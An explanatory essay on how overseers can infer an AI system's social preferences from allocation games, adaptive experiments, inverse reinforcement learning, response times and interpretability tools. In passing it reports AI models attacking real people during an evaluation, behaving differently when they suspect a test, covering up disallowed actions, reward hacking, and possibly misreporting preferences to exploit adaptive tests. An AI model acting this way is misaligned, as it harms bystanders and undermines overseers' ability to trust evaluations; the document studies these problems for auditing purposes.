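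None of these experiments measured an altruism weight. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026), which comes closest to an audience experiment in ordinary conversation, varied whether language models were told that someone was monitoring them and found changes in the diversity of their vocabulary. A model could well change its vocabulary for an audience and still divide money the same way.

### Imaginary recipients

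Suspecting a test can also make a chooser less generous, because the recipient in a test may not exist. If a model thinks there is only a 20% chance that the recipient is real and discounts the recipient's payoff accordingly, an altruism weight of 0.5 will look like 0.1. If it also discounts its own payoff by the same factor, the ratio of a to s stays the same, and its choices only look more erratic, as if its temperature were five times as high.

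A case from security testing shows how hard it is to excuse a model's behaviour on the grounds that it thought the setting was simulated. During one of AISI's evaluations in July 2026, an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

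Good behaviour in the same kind of test is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better when AISI replayed the incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the evaluation explains the change. Either would lead to fewer attacks in the replay, so counting attacks can't settle the disagreement, even over many replays.

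## Which further observations would narrow the ambiguity?

When two explanations predict the same choices, an observer can tell them apart only in a situation where their predictions differ. The observer can create such a situation by changing the options, leaving out the chooser's own payoff, or varying the chooser's partners and surroundings. The observer can also record more than the choice itself.

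### Picking the most informative games

Suppose an observer thinks that a chooser's altruism weight is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, and knows that s = 1, τ = 1 and the chooser has no envy or guilt. The table compares three choices the observer could offer.

| First option, compared with the second | Chance of taking it if a = 0 | Chance of taking it if a = 0.5 | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
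| 3 more for each party | 95% | 99% | 0.009 bits |
| 1 less for the chooser, 3 more for the other | 27% | 62% | 0.093 bits |
| 1 less for the chooser, 4 more for the other | 27% | 73% | 0.160 bits |

Expected information gain is the average amount by which seeing the choice will reduce the observer's uncertainty. One bit is what we learn from seeing how a fair coin landed. For any game,

gain = Σ P(θ) · P(choice | θ) · log₂[P(choice | θ)/P(choice)]

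The sum runs over every candidate set of weights θ and both possible choices, and P(choice) is the probability the observer predicts for that choice. If all the candidates give a choice the same probability, every logarithm is zero and the observer would learn nothing about θ from the game.

No game with payoffs from 1 to 5 gives more information on this question than those in the last row, such as (3, 5) against (4, 1). Each gives more than six times as much as the average of the 625 games that Stanley and colleagues drew from at random. But they wanted to compare many utility functions across a wide range of trade-offs, which a few hand-picked games would not have allowed.

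Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, choose questions one at a time using Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE). DOSE starts with a prior, asks the question with the highest expected information gain, and updates the prior by Bayes' rule before picking the next question, so each person gets a different sequence. Simpler adaptive methods discard part of the range of possible values after every answer, so one early mistake can eliminate the true value. DOSE uses the softmax rule to allow for mistakes and never rules a value out completely.

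Chapman and colleagues tested DOSE on 140 choices about gambles from each of 120 students, letting it decide the order of the questions. They treated the estimate from all 140 answers as the truth. After 20 questions, DOSE's estimates of risk and loss aversion were off by about 12%, compared with 21% to 22% when the questions came in random order. A random order needed roughly 45 to 55 questions to do as well. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) also reports simulations in which DOSE's estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods.

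These tests covered attitudes to risk and time, so the gain for social preferences could be larger or smaller. The idea also extends to other utility functions. *Step-DAD* (2025) trains a neural network to choose the questions, and includes a test with a CES function, the form that Andreoni and Miller used to describe giving. In that test, the network chooses which baskets of goods a simulated person compares.

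Adaptive design adds the assumptions that the observer's utility function is good enough to tell which questions are worth asking, and that the chooser answers each question on its merits. The observer can partly correct an error in the utility function by refitting the answers with another one afterwards. If early answers determine later offers, a chooser might do better by misrepresenting its preferences at the start. Chapman and colleagues consider this a minor concern in practice, but they surveyed members of the public, and an AI system that recognised the procedure could be better placed to exploit it.

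Better menus reduce the number of observations needed, but they can't separate hypotheses that make identical predictions for every menu available. For an observer deciding between agents P and Q, described earlier, the expected information gain from any two-person game is zero.

### Classifying preferences without a formula

An observer who doesn't trust any particular utility function can use the Equality Equivalence Test, which Kerschbamer (2015) proposed in *The Geometry of Distributional Preferences and a Non-Parametric Identification Approach*. The test shows only whether a person wants the other party to have more or less, and whether this preference depends on who is ahead.

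In the version he ran, people chose ten times between (10, 10) and an unequal allocation. The recipient's payoff in the unequal allocation was 13 in five of the questions and 7 in the other five, while the chooser's payoff ranged from 8 to 12. Someone who takes (9, 13) gives up one unit to give the other party three more, and is therefore benevolent even when behind. Someone who refuses (10, 13) prefers the other party to have less, even though their own payoff is the same either way. A person can be benevolent, neutral or malevolent when ahead, and any of the three when behind, which gives nine types. Four well-chosen questions are enough to identify the type.

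Of the 92 people who answered consistently in Kerschbamer's experiment, about 66% gave answers that fit benevolence both when ahead and when behind. About 24% fit some form of inequality aversion, and under 7% fit spite. However, almost half of the 92 also fit pure selfishness, because the steps between the options were large. The test could distinguish people from someone selfish only if they would pay at least about 33 cents to change the other person's payoff by a dollar. The moderate altruists in Bruhin and colleagues' study would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind, so they would have looked selfish here. Smaller steps solve this problem but require more questions.

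The test still assumes that people prefer more for themselves and that their attitude to the other person's payoff can change direction only at equality. Kerschbamer acknowledges that this excludes someone who thinks it fair to get 20% more than the other person but unfair to get 30% more. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2021), in *How to elicit distributional preferences*, modified the test to check the assumption about equality and found that it generally holds. The basic test also provides no measure of uncertainty, so a single mistaken choice can change the result without warning.

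In the four-weight notation, the test finds the sign of the weight on the other's payoff, which is a − α when the chooser is behind and a + β when the chooser is ahead. P and Q have the same values for both, so if they were perfectly consistent, they would give the same ten answers. The test would correctly classify both as benevolent, but it would not show how much of that benevolence is altruism.

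### Choices that leave the chooser out

To separate P from Q, the observer can ask the chooser to decide what someone else gets when the chooser gets no payoff. Self-interest and the comparison between payoffs then drop out of the utility, leaving a·y, so the observer can recover a/τ from the log-odds. Games with two payoffs provide only three numbers. Adding a/τ as the fourth determines all four weights, apart from their unit.

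Suppose P (a = 0.5) and Q (a = 0.3) both have τ = 1, and each chooses whether a recipient gets 5 or 3.

| How the chooser sees its own position | P gives 5 | Q gives 5 |
|---|---|---|
| It has no payoff to compare | 73% | 65% |
| It has a payoff of zero | 65% | 65% |

In the first row, about 120 repetitions would make the gap between P and Q two standard errors wide. In the second row, P and Q are tied again, because a chooser with a payoff of zero has less than the recipient, and P's envy cancels the difference in altruism. So the observer has to make sure that the chooser doesn't compare its own payoff with the recipient's. A prompt that says "you receive 0" could easily lead it to make that comparison.

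The observer also has to assume that the chooser gives a recipient's payoff the same weight whether or not its own payoff is at stake. If Q valued a recipient's payoff at 0.5 when deciding as an outsider and at 0.3 when its own payoff was at stake, it would match P in both kinds of choice, and the observer would mistake it for P.

*I Choose For You* (2026) studies how one person chooses between outcomes that only another person will receive. It imposes a different condition, called separability, to obtain a single ranking of the options. Roughly, a chooser who prefers one option to another for the recipient at one scale of payoff must prefer it at every scale. A chooser who favours a safe option for small amounts and a risky one for large amounts would violate this condition.

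Adding a second recipient partly tests the utility function. A chooser that simply adds up a·y for each recipient should care only about their total. A chooser that reliably prefers giving them 4 each to giving one 7 and the other 2 must dislike inequality between other people. The four-weight function has no term for this, since its penalties apply only to gaps between the chooser and someone else.

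These choices are also useful for studying a language model because the observer doesn't need to know what a payoff to the model means. But the observer can't tell from them why the model favours the recipient. If the model gains extra utility v from looking generous, its choices depend on a + v, as they do in a dictator game.

### Changing the partners

In an allocation game, the experimenter decides what each party receives, but outside such games an observer may not know what the parties want. If a cook carries onions to a pot that a colleague is using, the cook may enjoy making soup or may be helping the colleague. The observer can learn more by pairing the cook with someone who doesn't care about soup. The cook probably enjoys making soup if they still carry the onions, and was probably helping if they stop.

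Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this idea into a method. In a group of n agents, they assume that agent i acts on the reward

Rᵢ = rᵢ + (λᵢ/(n − 1)) · Σ rₖ

where the sum runs over the other agents. The intrinsic reward rᵢ is what the agent wants for itself, and λᵢ is its altruism level. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 values the others' average reward as much as its own, and one with a negative λ wants the others to do badly. With two agents, λ corresponds to a/s.

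Observing one group is provably not enough to determine the intrinsic rewards, even if the observer already knows every λ. One extra agent can be enough, because with n + 1 agents for an n-player task, the experimenter can place each agent in at least two groups. For a two-player task, this means three agents working in three different pairs. The observer can then recover every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant if and only if each agent's two sets of partners behave differently enough, so a new partner who behaves just like the old one adds no information. Formally, a matrix built from how the environment responds to the agent's actions in the two groups must have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

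This result also requires several assumptions about the agents:

- They know one another's intrinsic rewards.
- Each has the same λ towards every partner.
- They play a softmax equilibrium, in which each one's choices are a noisy best response to the others'.

Villin and Dimitrakakis drop the equilibrium assumption in their main practical method. It first estimates how the agents behave, then gives more weight to rewards under which that behaviour is close to optimal. They tested it on simulated agents, keeping the total amount of data the same whether it came from one group or several. In the table, an error of 1 is equivalent to random guessing.

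| Task | Error in altruism, several groups | Error in altruism, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Random three-player games | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Cooking task with three chefs | 0.008 | 0.076 |

The improvement in the first row depends partly on the method. A second method, which does assume a softmax equilibrium, had an error of only 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with several. This method had an advantage because the simulated agents did play such an equilibrium. It was less reliable in four-player games.

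The cooking task shows why it matters to separate the chefs' intrinsic rewards from their altruism. The chefs worked in pairs and were slightly antisocial, with λ between −0.25 and 0. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the chefs' intrinsic rewards, then used them to build an artificial partner whose altruism they could set to any level. With data from all three pairs, the partner behaved almost exactly like one built from the true rewards. An earlier method that did not separate the two produced partners that were no more helpful when set to be more altruistic, and sometimes did harm.

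The assumption that λ is the same for everyone is strong. Quillien (2023) argues that people have good reason to care how much a particular person values them, because it affects whom to trust or avoid. That information would be of little use if everyone were equally generous to all. The language models that Abels and colleagues tested also put about half their payoff weight on passive recipients and almost none on scripted partners. An observer could estimate a separate λ for each partner, but then every new group would add unknowns as well as data.

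The method also does not distinguish altruism from guilt, because its reward function has no penalty for inequality. If an agent helps only partners who are worse off, the model can represent this behaviour only as a single altruism level or as the result of intrinsic rewards.

### Changing the environment

An observer can also watch the same agent in different surroundings. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that always walks to square x in a maze. The agent may want only x, or it may also like square y, which lies on one of the shortest routes to x. The observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, y has some value to the agent, and the observer learns roughly how much relative to x.

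Amin and Singh distinguish this kind of ambiguity, which a new experiment can remove, from ambiguity about how to write the reward down. No experiment can reveal the unit of the reward or whether the agent receives some constant amount everywhere. They prove that an observer who can freely redesign the environment needs few experiments to learn everything else.

The observer first finds the agent's best and worst states through direct comparisons. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, and those odds show where the state lies between the two extremes. The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed on a scale from 0 to 1. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.001, about 30 experiments are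 enough. Each experiment is large, though, because the observer sees what the agent would do in every state.

Few observers have this much control, so Amin and Singh also consider an observer who must pick from a fixed set of environments, such as mazes with different walls. An observer who always picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions does nearly as well as one who follows the best possible strategy. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also has the observer choose environments one after another.

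These results apply to allocations if we treat each allocation as a state. The gambles would then show how strongly even a perfectly consistent chooser prefers one option to another. But knowing every utility would still not separate P from Q, because each two-person allocation has the same utility under P as under Q. Amin and Singh would count P and Q as having the same reward function.

The proof also assumes an agent that never makes a mistake, so a single slip could rule out the true reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) drops this assumption and shows that, for agents that choose with softmax-like randomness, two environments that differ in the right way are typically enough to identify the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea to several agents that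 share one reward but act in different environments. It also proves that identification can fail when the environment contains exogenous variables, which change regardless of what the agents do.

All of this work assumes that the reward stays the same when the environment changes. But Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe's estimates of guilt and Kantian concern differed between the neutral and market wording, in some cases by a lot. If a new setting changes what the chooser cares about, comparing settings can mislead the observer about the chooser's preferences in both.

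### Speed and strength of preference

A single choice doesn't show how strongly someone preferred the option they picked. How long they hesitated can help indicate this, because people usually take longer when the options seem about equally good.

In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can use decision time as a clue to someone's preferences. They recorded 16 "dictators" choosing between ways of dividing points with another person. Then 46 observers watched 12 decisions by each dictator and estimated which division that dictator would like best. The observers always saw the two options. Depending on the condition, they also saw the choice, the time it took, both or neither.

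| What observers saw besides the options | Correlation between final estimates and true preferences |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Decision time | 0.41 |
| Choice | 0.84 |
| Choice and decision time | 0.84 |

If a dictator takes a long time to choose between keeping 50% and keeping 70%, their ideal share is probably near 60%, about equally far from both. An observer can infer this without seeing the choice.

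The decision times contained more information than the observers extracted. When Bavard and colleagues estimated the dictators' preferences from times alone, the estimates correlated at 0.83 with those from choices alone. The observers came close to an ideal Bayesian learner when they saw only choices, but fell well short when they saw only times. Seeing both helped them no more than seeing the choices alone, perhaps because noise in the dictators' choices or the observers' judgements left little room for improvement.

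*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) presents a method for estimating the parameters of a utility function from choices and response times together. Any such method needs a model of how preferences affect response time. In a common model, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person decides, and it builds up faster when the difference in utility is larger. If a person is slow because they are tired or find the numbers confusing, the observer will mistake this for a weak preference.

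A language model that answers with a single letter does about the same amount of computation for an easy choice as for a hard one, so an observer can learn little about its preferences from its response time. The probabilities it gives to the possible answers are a better substitute for response time. As Buchanan and Foster showed for risk, an observer with access to an open-weight model's scores can read the log-odds of a choice from one run. Estimating the same log-odds from repeated choices, with a standard error of 0.1, would require about 425 repetitions of a game in which the model chooses one option 62% of the time.

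This precision also makes the utility function easier to test. The scores from three suitable games determine what a linear four-weight function predicts for every other two-person allocation. For P or Q, the predicted log-odds of taking (3, 5) over (4, 2) are 0.6. If the model's scores give 1.2 whichever option comes first, the observer can tell that the function is wrong without running thousands of repetitions.

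The observer has to assume that the scores reflect the allocations more than their letter labels or the wording. If a model reasons before it answers, its scores for the final letter may mostly reflect a conclusion it has already written down. The observer would then have to sample many separate runs of reasoning to see how often the model reaches each conclusion, which loses much of the efficiency gained by using the scores.

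Speeds and scores both measure the size of a difference in utility, so neither can show which motives produced it. P and Q would have the same scores in every two-person game, and they would also hesitate equally if hesitation depended only on the difference in utility.

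## What could an overseer conclude from a fitted preference profile?

An overseer who fits a preference profile to an AI system's choices will usually find several sets of weights that explain those choices equally well. Before looking for evidence to distinguish them, the overseer can check whether their differences matter for the decision at hand.

### When ambiguity does no harm

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this check into a formal test. They describe a source of data as a function f, which turns the true reward function R into whatever the observer sees. They describe the intended use as a function g, which turns R into whatever the observer wants to know. With unlimited data, the observer learns f(R) and nothing more. That is enough if, for every pair of reward functions,

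f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

For the data to settle the observer's question, any two reward functions that produce the same data must give the same answer to it. The observer can then use either one without knowing which is true. If this condition fails, better statistics won't help, because Skalse and colleagues show that anything computed from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data.

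For agents P and Q, f gives the same choice probabilities for every two-person allocation. Whether an overseer can treat the two agents as interchangeable depends on g.

| What the overseer wants to know | P (a = 0.5) | Q (a = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| How often it takes (3, 5) over (4, 2) | 65% | 65% |
| Whether it would rather a person got 5 or 3, when it has no payoff | 5 | 5 |
| Whether it will bear a cost of 0.4 to bring a person one unit, when it has no payoff | Yes | No |
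| How often it would take (3, 5) over (4, 2) if retraining removed its envy and guilt | 73% | 55% |

The third row describes a system that can help someone by giving up something else it values, such as finishing another task on time. Helping is worth 0.5 to P and 0.3 to Q, so if what they give up is worth 0.4, a perfectly consistent P helps and a perfectly consistent Q refuses. With some noise (τ = 1), P helps 52% of the time and Q helps 48%. If helping and what they give up are both worth ten times as much, the rates are 73% and 27%. What the system gives up can't be part of its own payoff, because the choice would then be another two-person allocation, and P and Q would behave alike again.

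The overseer may not need to know the altruism weight exactly. If none of the four weights is negative, P and Q are the extremes among the agents that fit the data, so the altruism weight lies between 0.3 and 0.5. Every such agent would help if it had to give up less than 0.3, and refuse if it had to give up more than 0.5. The overseer needs more evidence only for amounts in between.

In the last row, a developer retrains the system to ignore gaps between payoffs. P and Q behave identically before the retraining but differently afterward, because the gap terms had masked the difference in their altruism. So a profile that predicts a system's current choices perfectly may be a poor guide to how the system will respond to further training.

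### When the setting changes

Skalse and colleagues found that in a fixed environment, most of the data sources they studied are enough to work out the best course of action. They also proved that values learned in one environment can fail badly when used in another.

Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and a system's choices show that the action is worth 1 to it on average. Both outcomes could be worth 1, but A could also be worth 5 and B −3, or the reverse, and the choices would be the same. If A becomes 90% likely when the system is in use, the action is worth 1, 4.2 or −2.2 in these three cases, so the observer can't tell whether the system will take it.

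In the general result, the values that fit the test data can imply any worth for an action whose consequences have changed. The result holds for softmax choosers as well as perfectly consistent ones. It assumes that the reward can depend on what happens after an action, and Skalse and colleagues note that it is weaker without this assumption.

Allocation games avoid the problem when each option's outcome is certain, because the observer can then value every outcome separately. The problem returns when an overseer studies a system that sends messages or runs code, since the same action can have different consequences in a test and in real use. The overseer can reduce the problem by varying the odds of each outcome during testing.

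These results also assume unlimited data and a correct choice rule, which a real overseer rarely has.

### What an honest report would contain

An overseer could report a preference profile by describing what remains uncertain under each set of assumptions. Skalse and colleagues handle ambiguity this way, whereas other researchers often add assumptions until only one answer is left.

Suppose an auditor tests a system that could be P or Q. The auditor runs 10,000 plays of each of the three games that reveal everything two-person allocations can, and sets τ = 1 as the unit. On average, the results would support the following estimates.

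| Quantity | Estimate | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff it would give up to bring the other one unit, when ahead | 1.00 (95% range 0.82 to 1.18) | More plays |
| The same, when behind | 0.43 (95% range 0.32 to 0.53) | More plays |
| Altruism, if every weight lies between −1 and 1 | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Another kind of evidence |
| Altruism, if no weight is negative | 0.3 to 0.5 | Another kind of evidence |
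| Altruism, if guilt is also no larger than envy | 0.4 to 0.5 | Another kind of evidence |

Sampling error extends each end of the altruism ranges by at most about 0.06. More plays would remove that error but would not narrow the underlying ranges.

The assumptions in the last two rows lead to different conclusions about the same system. An auditor who assumes that guilt is no larger than envy, as Fehr and Schmidt did, can conclude that the system has no reason to refuse to help at a cost of 0.4, while one who assumes only that no weight is negative can't tell whether it has a reason. A reader has to know which assumption a conclusion depends on to judge how far to trust it.

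An auditor who uses Bayes' rule should also report how much the answer depends on the prior. The table gives the conclusions of three observers who see unlimited choices from the system. All three start with independent normal priors on the weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, but centre them on different values.

| Where the observer centred the prior | Final estimate of altruism | Probability that the system helps at a cost of 0.4 |
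|---|---|---|
| All weights at 0 | 0.45 | 58% |
| Self-interest at 1, the rest at 0 | 0.20 | 21% |
| Altruism at 1, the rest at 0 | 0.70 | 88% |

More allocation choices would not bring these observers closer to agreement. If a report gave only the 58% figure, a reader could easily mistake it for a finding about the system, when much of it comes from the prior.

A single altruism score hides all of this. If a regulator required a score of at least 0.4, the same system could pass with an auditor who assumes no guilt and gives it 0.5, but fail with one who assumes no envy and gives it 0.3, although both auditors predict the same behaviour in every two-person game. A stable score can also mislead. If retraining turned P into Q, the results of every allocation game would stay the same, and so would the score.

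Stanley and colleagues argue that placing everyone in the same seven-dimensional space of preferences lets researchers compare studies, pool their results and choose better priors. This can work for comparing behaviour, provided that everyone uses the same games and the same utility function. But Stanley and colleagues warn that fitting a utility function can recover only the distinctions that the function can represent. Scores should therefore be reported with the utility function used to fit them.

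Abels and colleagues give a 95% interval for each of their estimates. The interval accounts for noise and for uncertainty about a model's habits, but it can't account for the ambiguity between envy and guilt, because their function has only one penalty for a gap in payoffs, whoever gets more.

The report should also describe the tested domain, including the payoff sizes, the recipient, the wording of the prompt and the version of the system. In one profile, Abels and colleagues instructed language models to care only about the environment, which corresponds to an environmental weight of 1. The average estimated weight was 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.879 in the public goods game, but only 0.423 in the common-pool resource dilemma. Anyone who saw only one of these averages would misjudge how well the models followed the instruction. Some models' estimates also shift with the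 wording, and some models behave differently when they suspect a test, so the report should say whether the auditor checked for either.

### Are decisions the right evidence?

Abels and colleagues conclude that judging whether AI agents are aligned will centrally involve evaluating what they value through their decisions, rather than through what they report or have been told to value. Their results give this view some support. When models were instructed to hold particular values, the estimates from one game generally correlated with those from another nearly as strongly as the instructed values did, and sometimes more strongly. An auditor who watched a model play one game without seeing its instructions could therefore generally have predicted the estimates from another game nearly as well as someone who had the instructions.

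A model fitted to the collective-risk dilemma predicted behaviour in each of the other two games better than a model fitted to the remaining game did, for all three language models and all six measures of accuracy. Abels and colleagues suggest that the dilemma shares features with both other games, since contributing is costly, as in the public goods game, but can also prevent a collective loss.

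However, the simple allocation choices in the same study were also decisions, and they poorly predicted how uninstructed models played the games. So the evidence favours watching decisions in situations similar to those the overseer cares about. It gives less support to the idea that any decision is better evidence than a report.

Allocation games may cover too little of what an AI system might value. The utility function contains only two payoffs and the gap between them, with no term for telling the truth or staying within set limits. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions AI systems that aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and others that tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. An overseer could not predict from a precise estimate of altruism whether a system would attempt such a cover-up.

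Rare conduct is hard to predict even when it involves only payoffs. Suppose P is well ahead of another party and can gain 10 units by reducing that party's payoff by 30. The utility difference is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10, so at τ = 1 the softmax rule predicts that P will do this about once in 22,000 opportunities. If P also ignores the payoffs and picks at random in 0.1% of its choices, it will choose the harmful option about once in 1,800 opportunities, or 12 times as often.

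The auditor would almost certainly miss a lapse rate of 0.1% in small-stakes games. If P takes the better option 73% of the time, lapses at that rate lower the figure by about 0.02 percentage points, and the auditor would need around 15 million plays for the change to reach two standard errors. The softmax rule can therefore fit ordinary choices extremely well and still be badly wrong about the most important ones.

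Testing high-stakes choices directly is also difficult. If an auditor sees no harmful choices in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful choices is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials, each realistic enough to count as evidence.

Allocation games have some uses on either view. They are easy to repeat, so an overseer can run the same set on every version of a system and investigate if the results change. They can also provide evidence against a developer's claims. If a developer says that a system gives everyone's interests equal weight, but it keeps everything for itself in many differently worded games, the developer should explain the discrepancy. Fair choices in the games are weaker evidence for such a claim, since a system can divide points fairly and still behave badly elsewhere.

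### Auditing the goals that training produced

Some researchers have applied the same kind of inference to a language model's ordinary text to find out what goals it learned in training. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language by rewarding text that a classifier rated as less toxic. They then tried to recover this known reward from what the models wrote.

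For each prompt, they paired a non-toxic output from the trained model with a toxic one from the model before that training. They fitted a reward function that scored the trained model's output higher, with a heavier penalty for pairs it ranked the wrong way round. The recovered rewards correctly classified 84% of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50%, no better than chance. This suggests that the method detects something about the training rather than just recognising toxic words.

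Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train fresh models. For the smaller model, the chance of a toxic output fell from 12.4% before training to 6.7% with the original reward and 6.2% with the recovered one. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.2% and 22.3%, respectively. The larger model is a weak test of the recovered reward, because even the original reward had hardly any effect.

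Eight of the rewards recovered for the smaller model performed about equally well, but some mainly punished toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits a given purpose. Choosing a version is reasonable for someone training a new model, but it doesn't show an auditor what an existing model is aiming for.

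*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayes' rule to infer a probability distribution over possible rewards. Each reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of a text, and the probability that the model prefers one text to another follows the softmax rule. The calculation therefore has the same form as for allocations, with text features in place of payoffs. But the method treats whatever the model wrote after training as if the model had chosen it over what it wrote before, although nobody offered the trained model that choice.

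The estimated reward ranked the trained model's text higher in 75% of pairs for a Llama model with about one billion parameters and in 77% for one with eight billion. When Bou and colleagues repeated this with models trained to be helpful, the rate was about 73% for both sizes.

Their most useful finding for an overseer came from training new models on the inferred reward. They updated the posterior in five rounds and trained a new model on the average reward after each one. The reward from round one led to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. That model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward. Training a model on an inferred objective requires a less ambiguous estimate than predicting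 choices does.

Uncertainty in the estimated reward helped identify outputs from prompts into which Bou and colleagues had inserted irrelevant keywords. In pairs of one affected and one clean output, the estimated reward was more uncertain for the affected one 86% to 88% of the time. A toxicity classifier that used only the text picked out the affected one 55% to 58% of the time, where chance is 50%.

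Bou and colleagues also report that the posterior narrowed in every round, which they take as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. This overstates what they measured, which is the posterior's overall volume. That volume can shrink towards zero while one direction stays wide. Unlimited choices would let an observer of P or Q determine three combinations of weights exactly, reducing the volume to zero, but the altruism weight would remain just as ambiguous.

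Their approximation can make this worse because it gives each weight a separate uncertainty and ignores how the weights trade off against one another. With 10,000 plays of each of the three allocation games and all the priors centred on zero, it would give an altruism weight of about 0.45 ± 0.04, but the correct margin is about ± 0.49. An overseer who saw the smaller margin would feel sure that the system would give up a payoff of 0.4 to help, even though the choices can't determine whether it would.

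Both teams also knew the goal they were looking for and had copies of the model from before and after training. An auditor can use their methods to check whether a model learned a particular goal, but finding a goal that nobody suspects is harder, partly because the auditor would not know which texts to compare. Bou and colleagues add that a reward built from fixed features may be too simple for complex behaviour, and that they tested only small and medium-sized models.

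### Evidence from inside the model

Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity if each can separate reward functions that the other can't. In a fixed environment, most sources based on behaviour are ambiguous in similar ways, so adding more of them may not help much. A model's internal activity is a different kind of source, and it could differ between two systems that make the same choices.

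*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces one way to read this activity, a pair of language models called a natural language autoencoder. The first model describes a piece of internal activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activity.

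Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods to support these findings. They also ran a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the autoencoder did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the misaligned model's training data. This benchmark is closer to a real audit than recovering a known toxicity reward, though the model's faults were still introduced on purpose.

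However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. A description could help the second model reconstruct the activity and still mislead a human reader, so it is worth checking against other evidence.

An overseer could treat such a description as one more observation in Bayes' rule. Suppose that, after the overseer has seen all the allocation choices, P is twice as likely as Q. A tool then describes the system as bothered by having less than the other party, which fits P because P, unlike Q, has envy. If the tool produces this description for 60% of systems like P and 20% of systems like Q, the odds rise from 2:1 to 6:1, and the probability of P rises from 67% to 86%. If the rates are instead 45% and 40%, the probability rises only to 69%.

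To find those rates, researchers would have to test the tool on models whose preferences they already know. Ten similar descriptions of the same model would also be much weaker evidence than ten independent observations, because the tool could be making the same mistake each time.

Developers are putting more effort into such tools, partly because other evidence is getting weaker. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

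Anthropic's team does not yet consider tools that translate internal activity into text reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An overseer could still use them to decide which systems or situations to examine more closely. When a translation and a system's choices suggest conflicting explanations, the overseer can test the system in a situation where those explanations predict different behaviour, such as asking P or Q to help someone when it receives no payoff itself.
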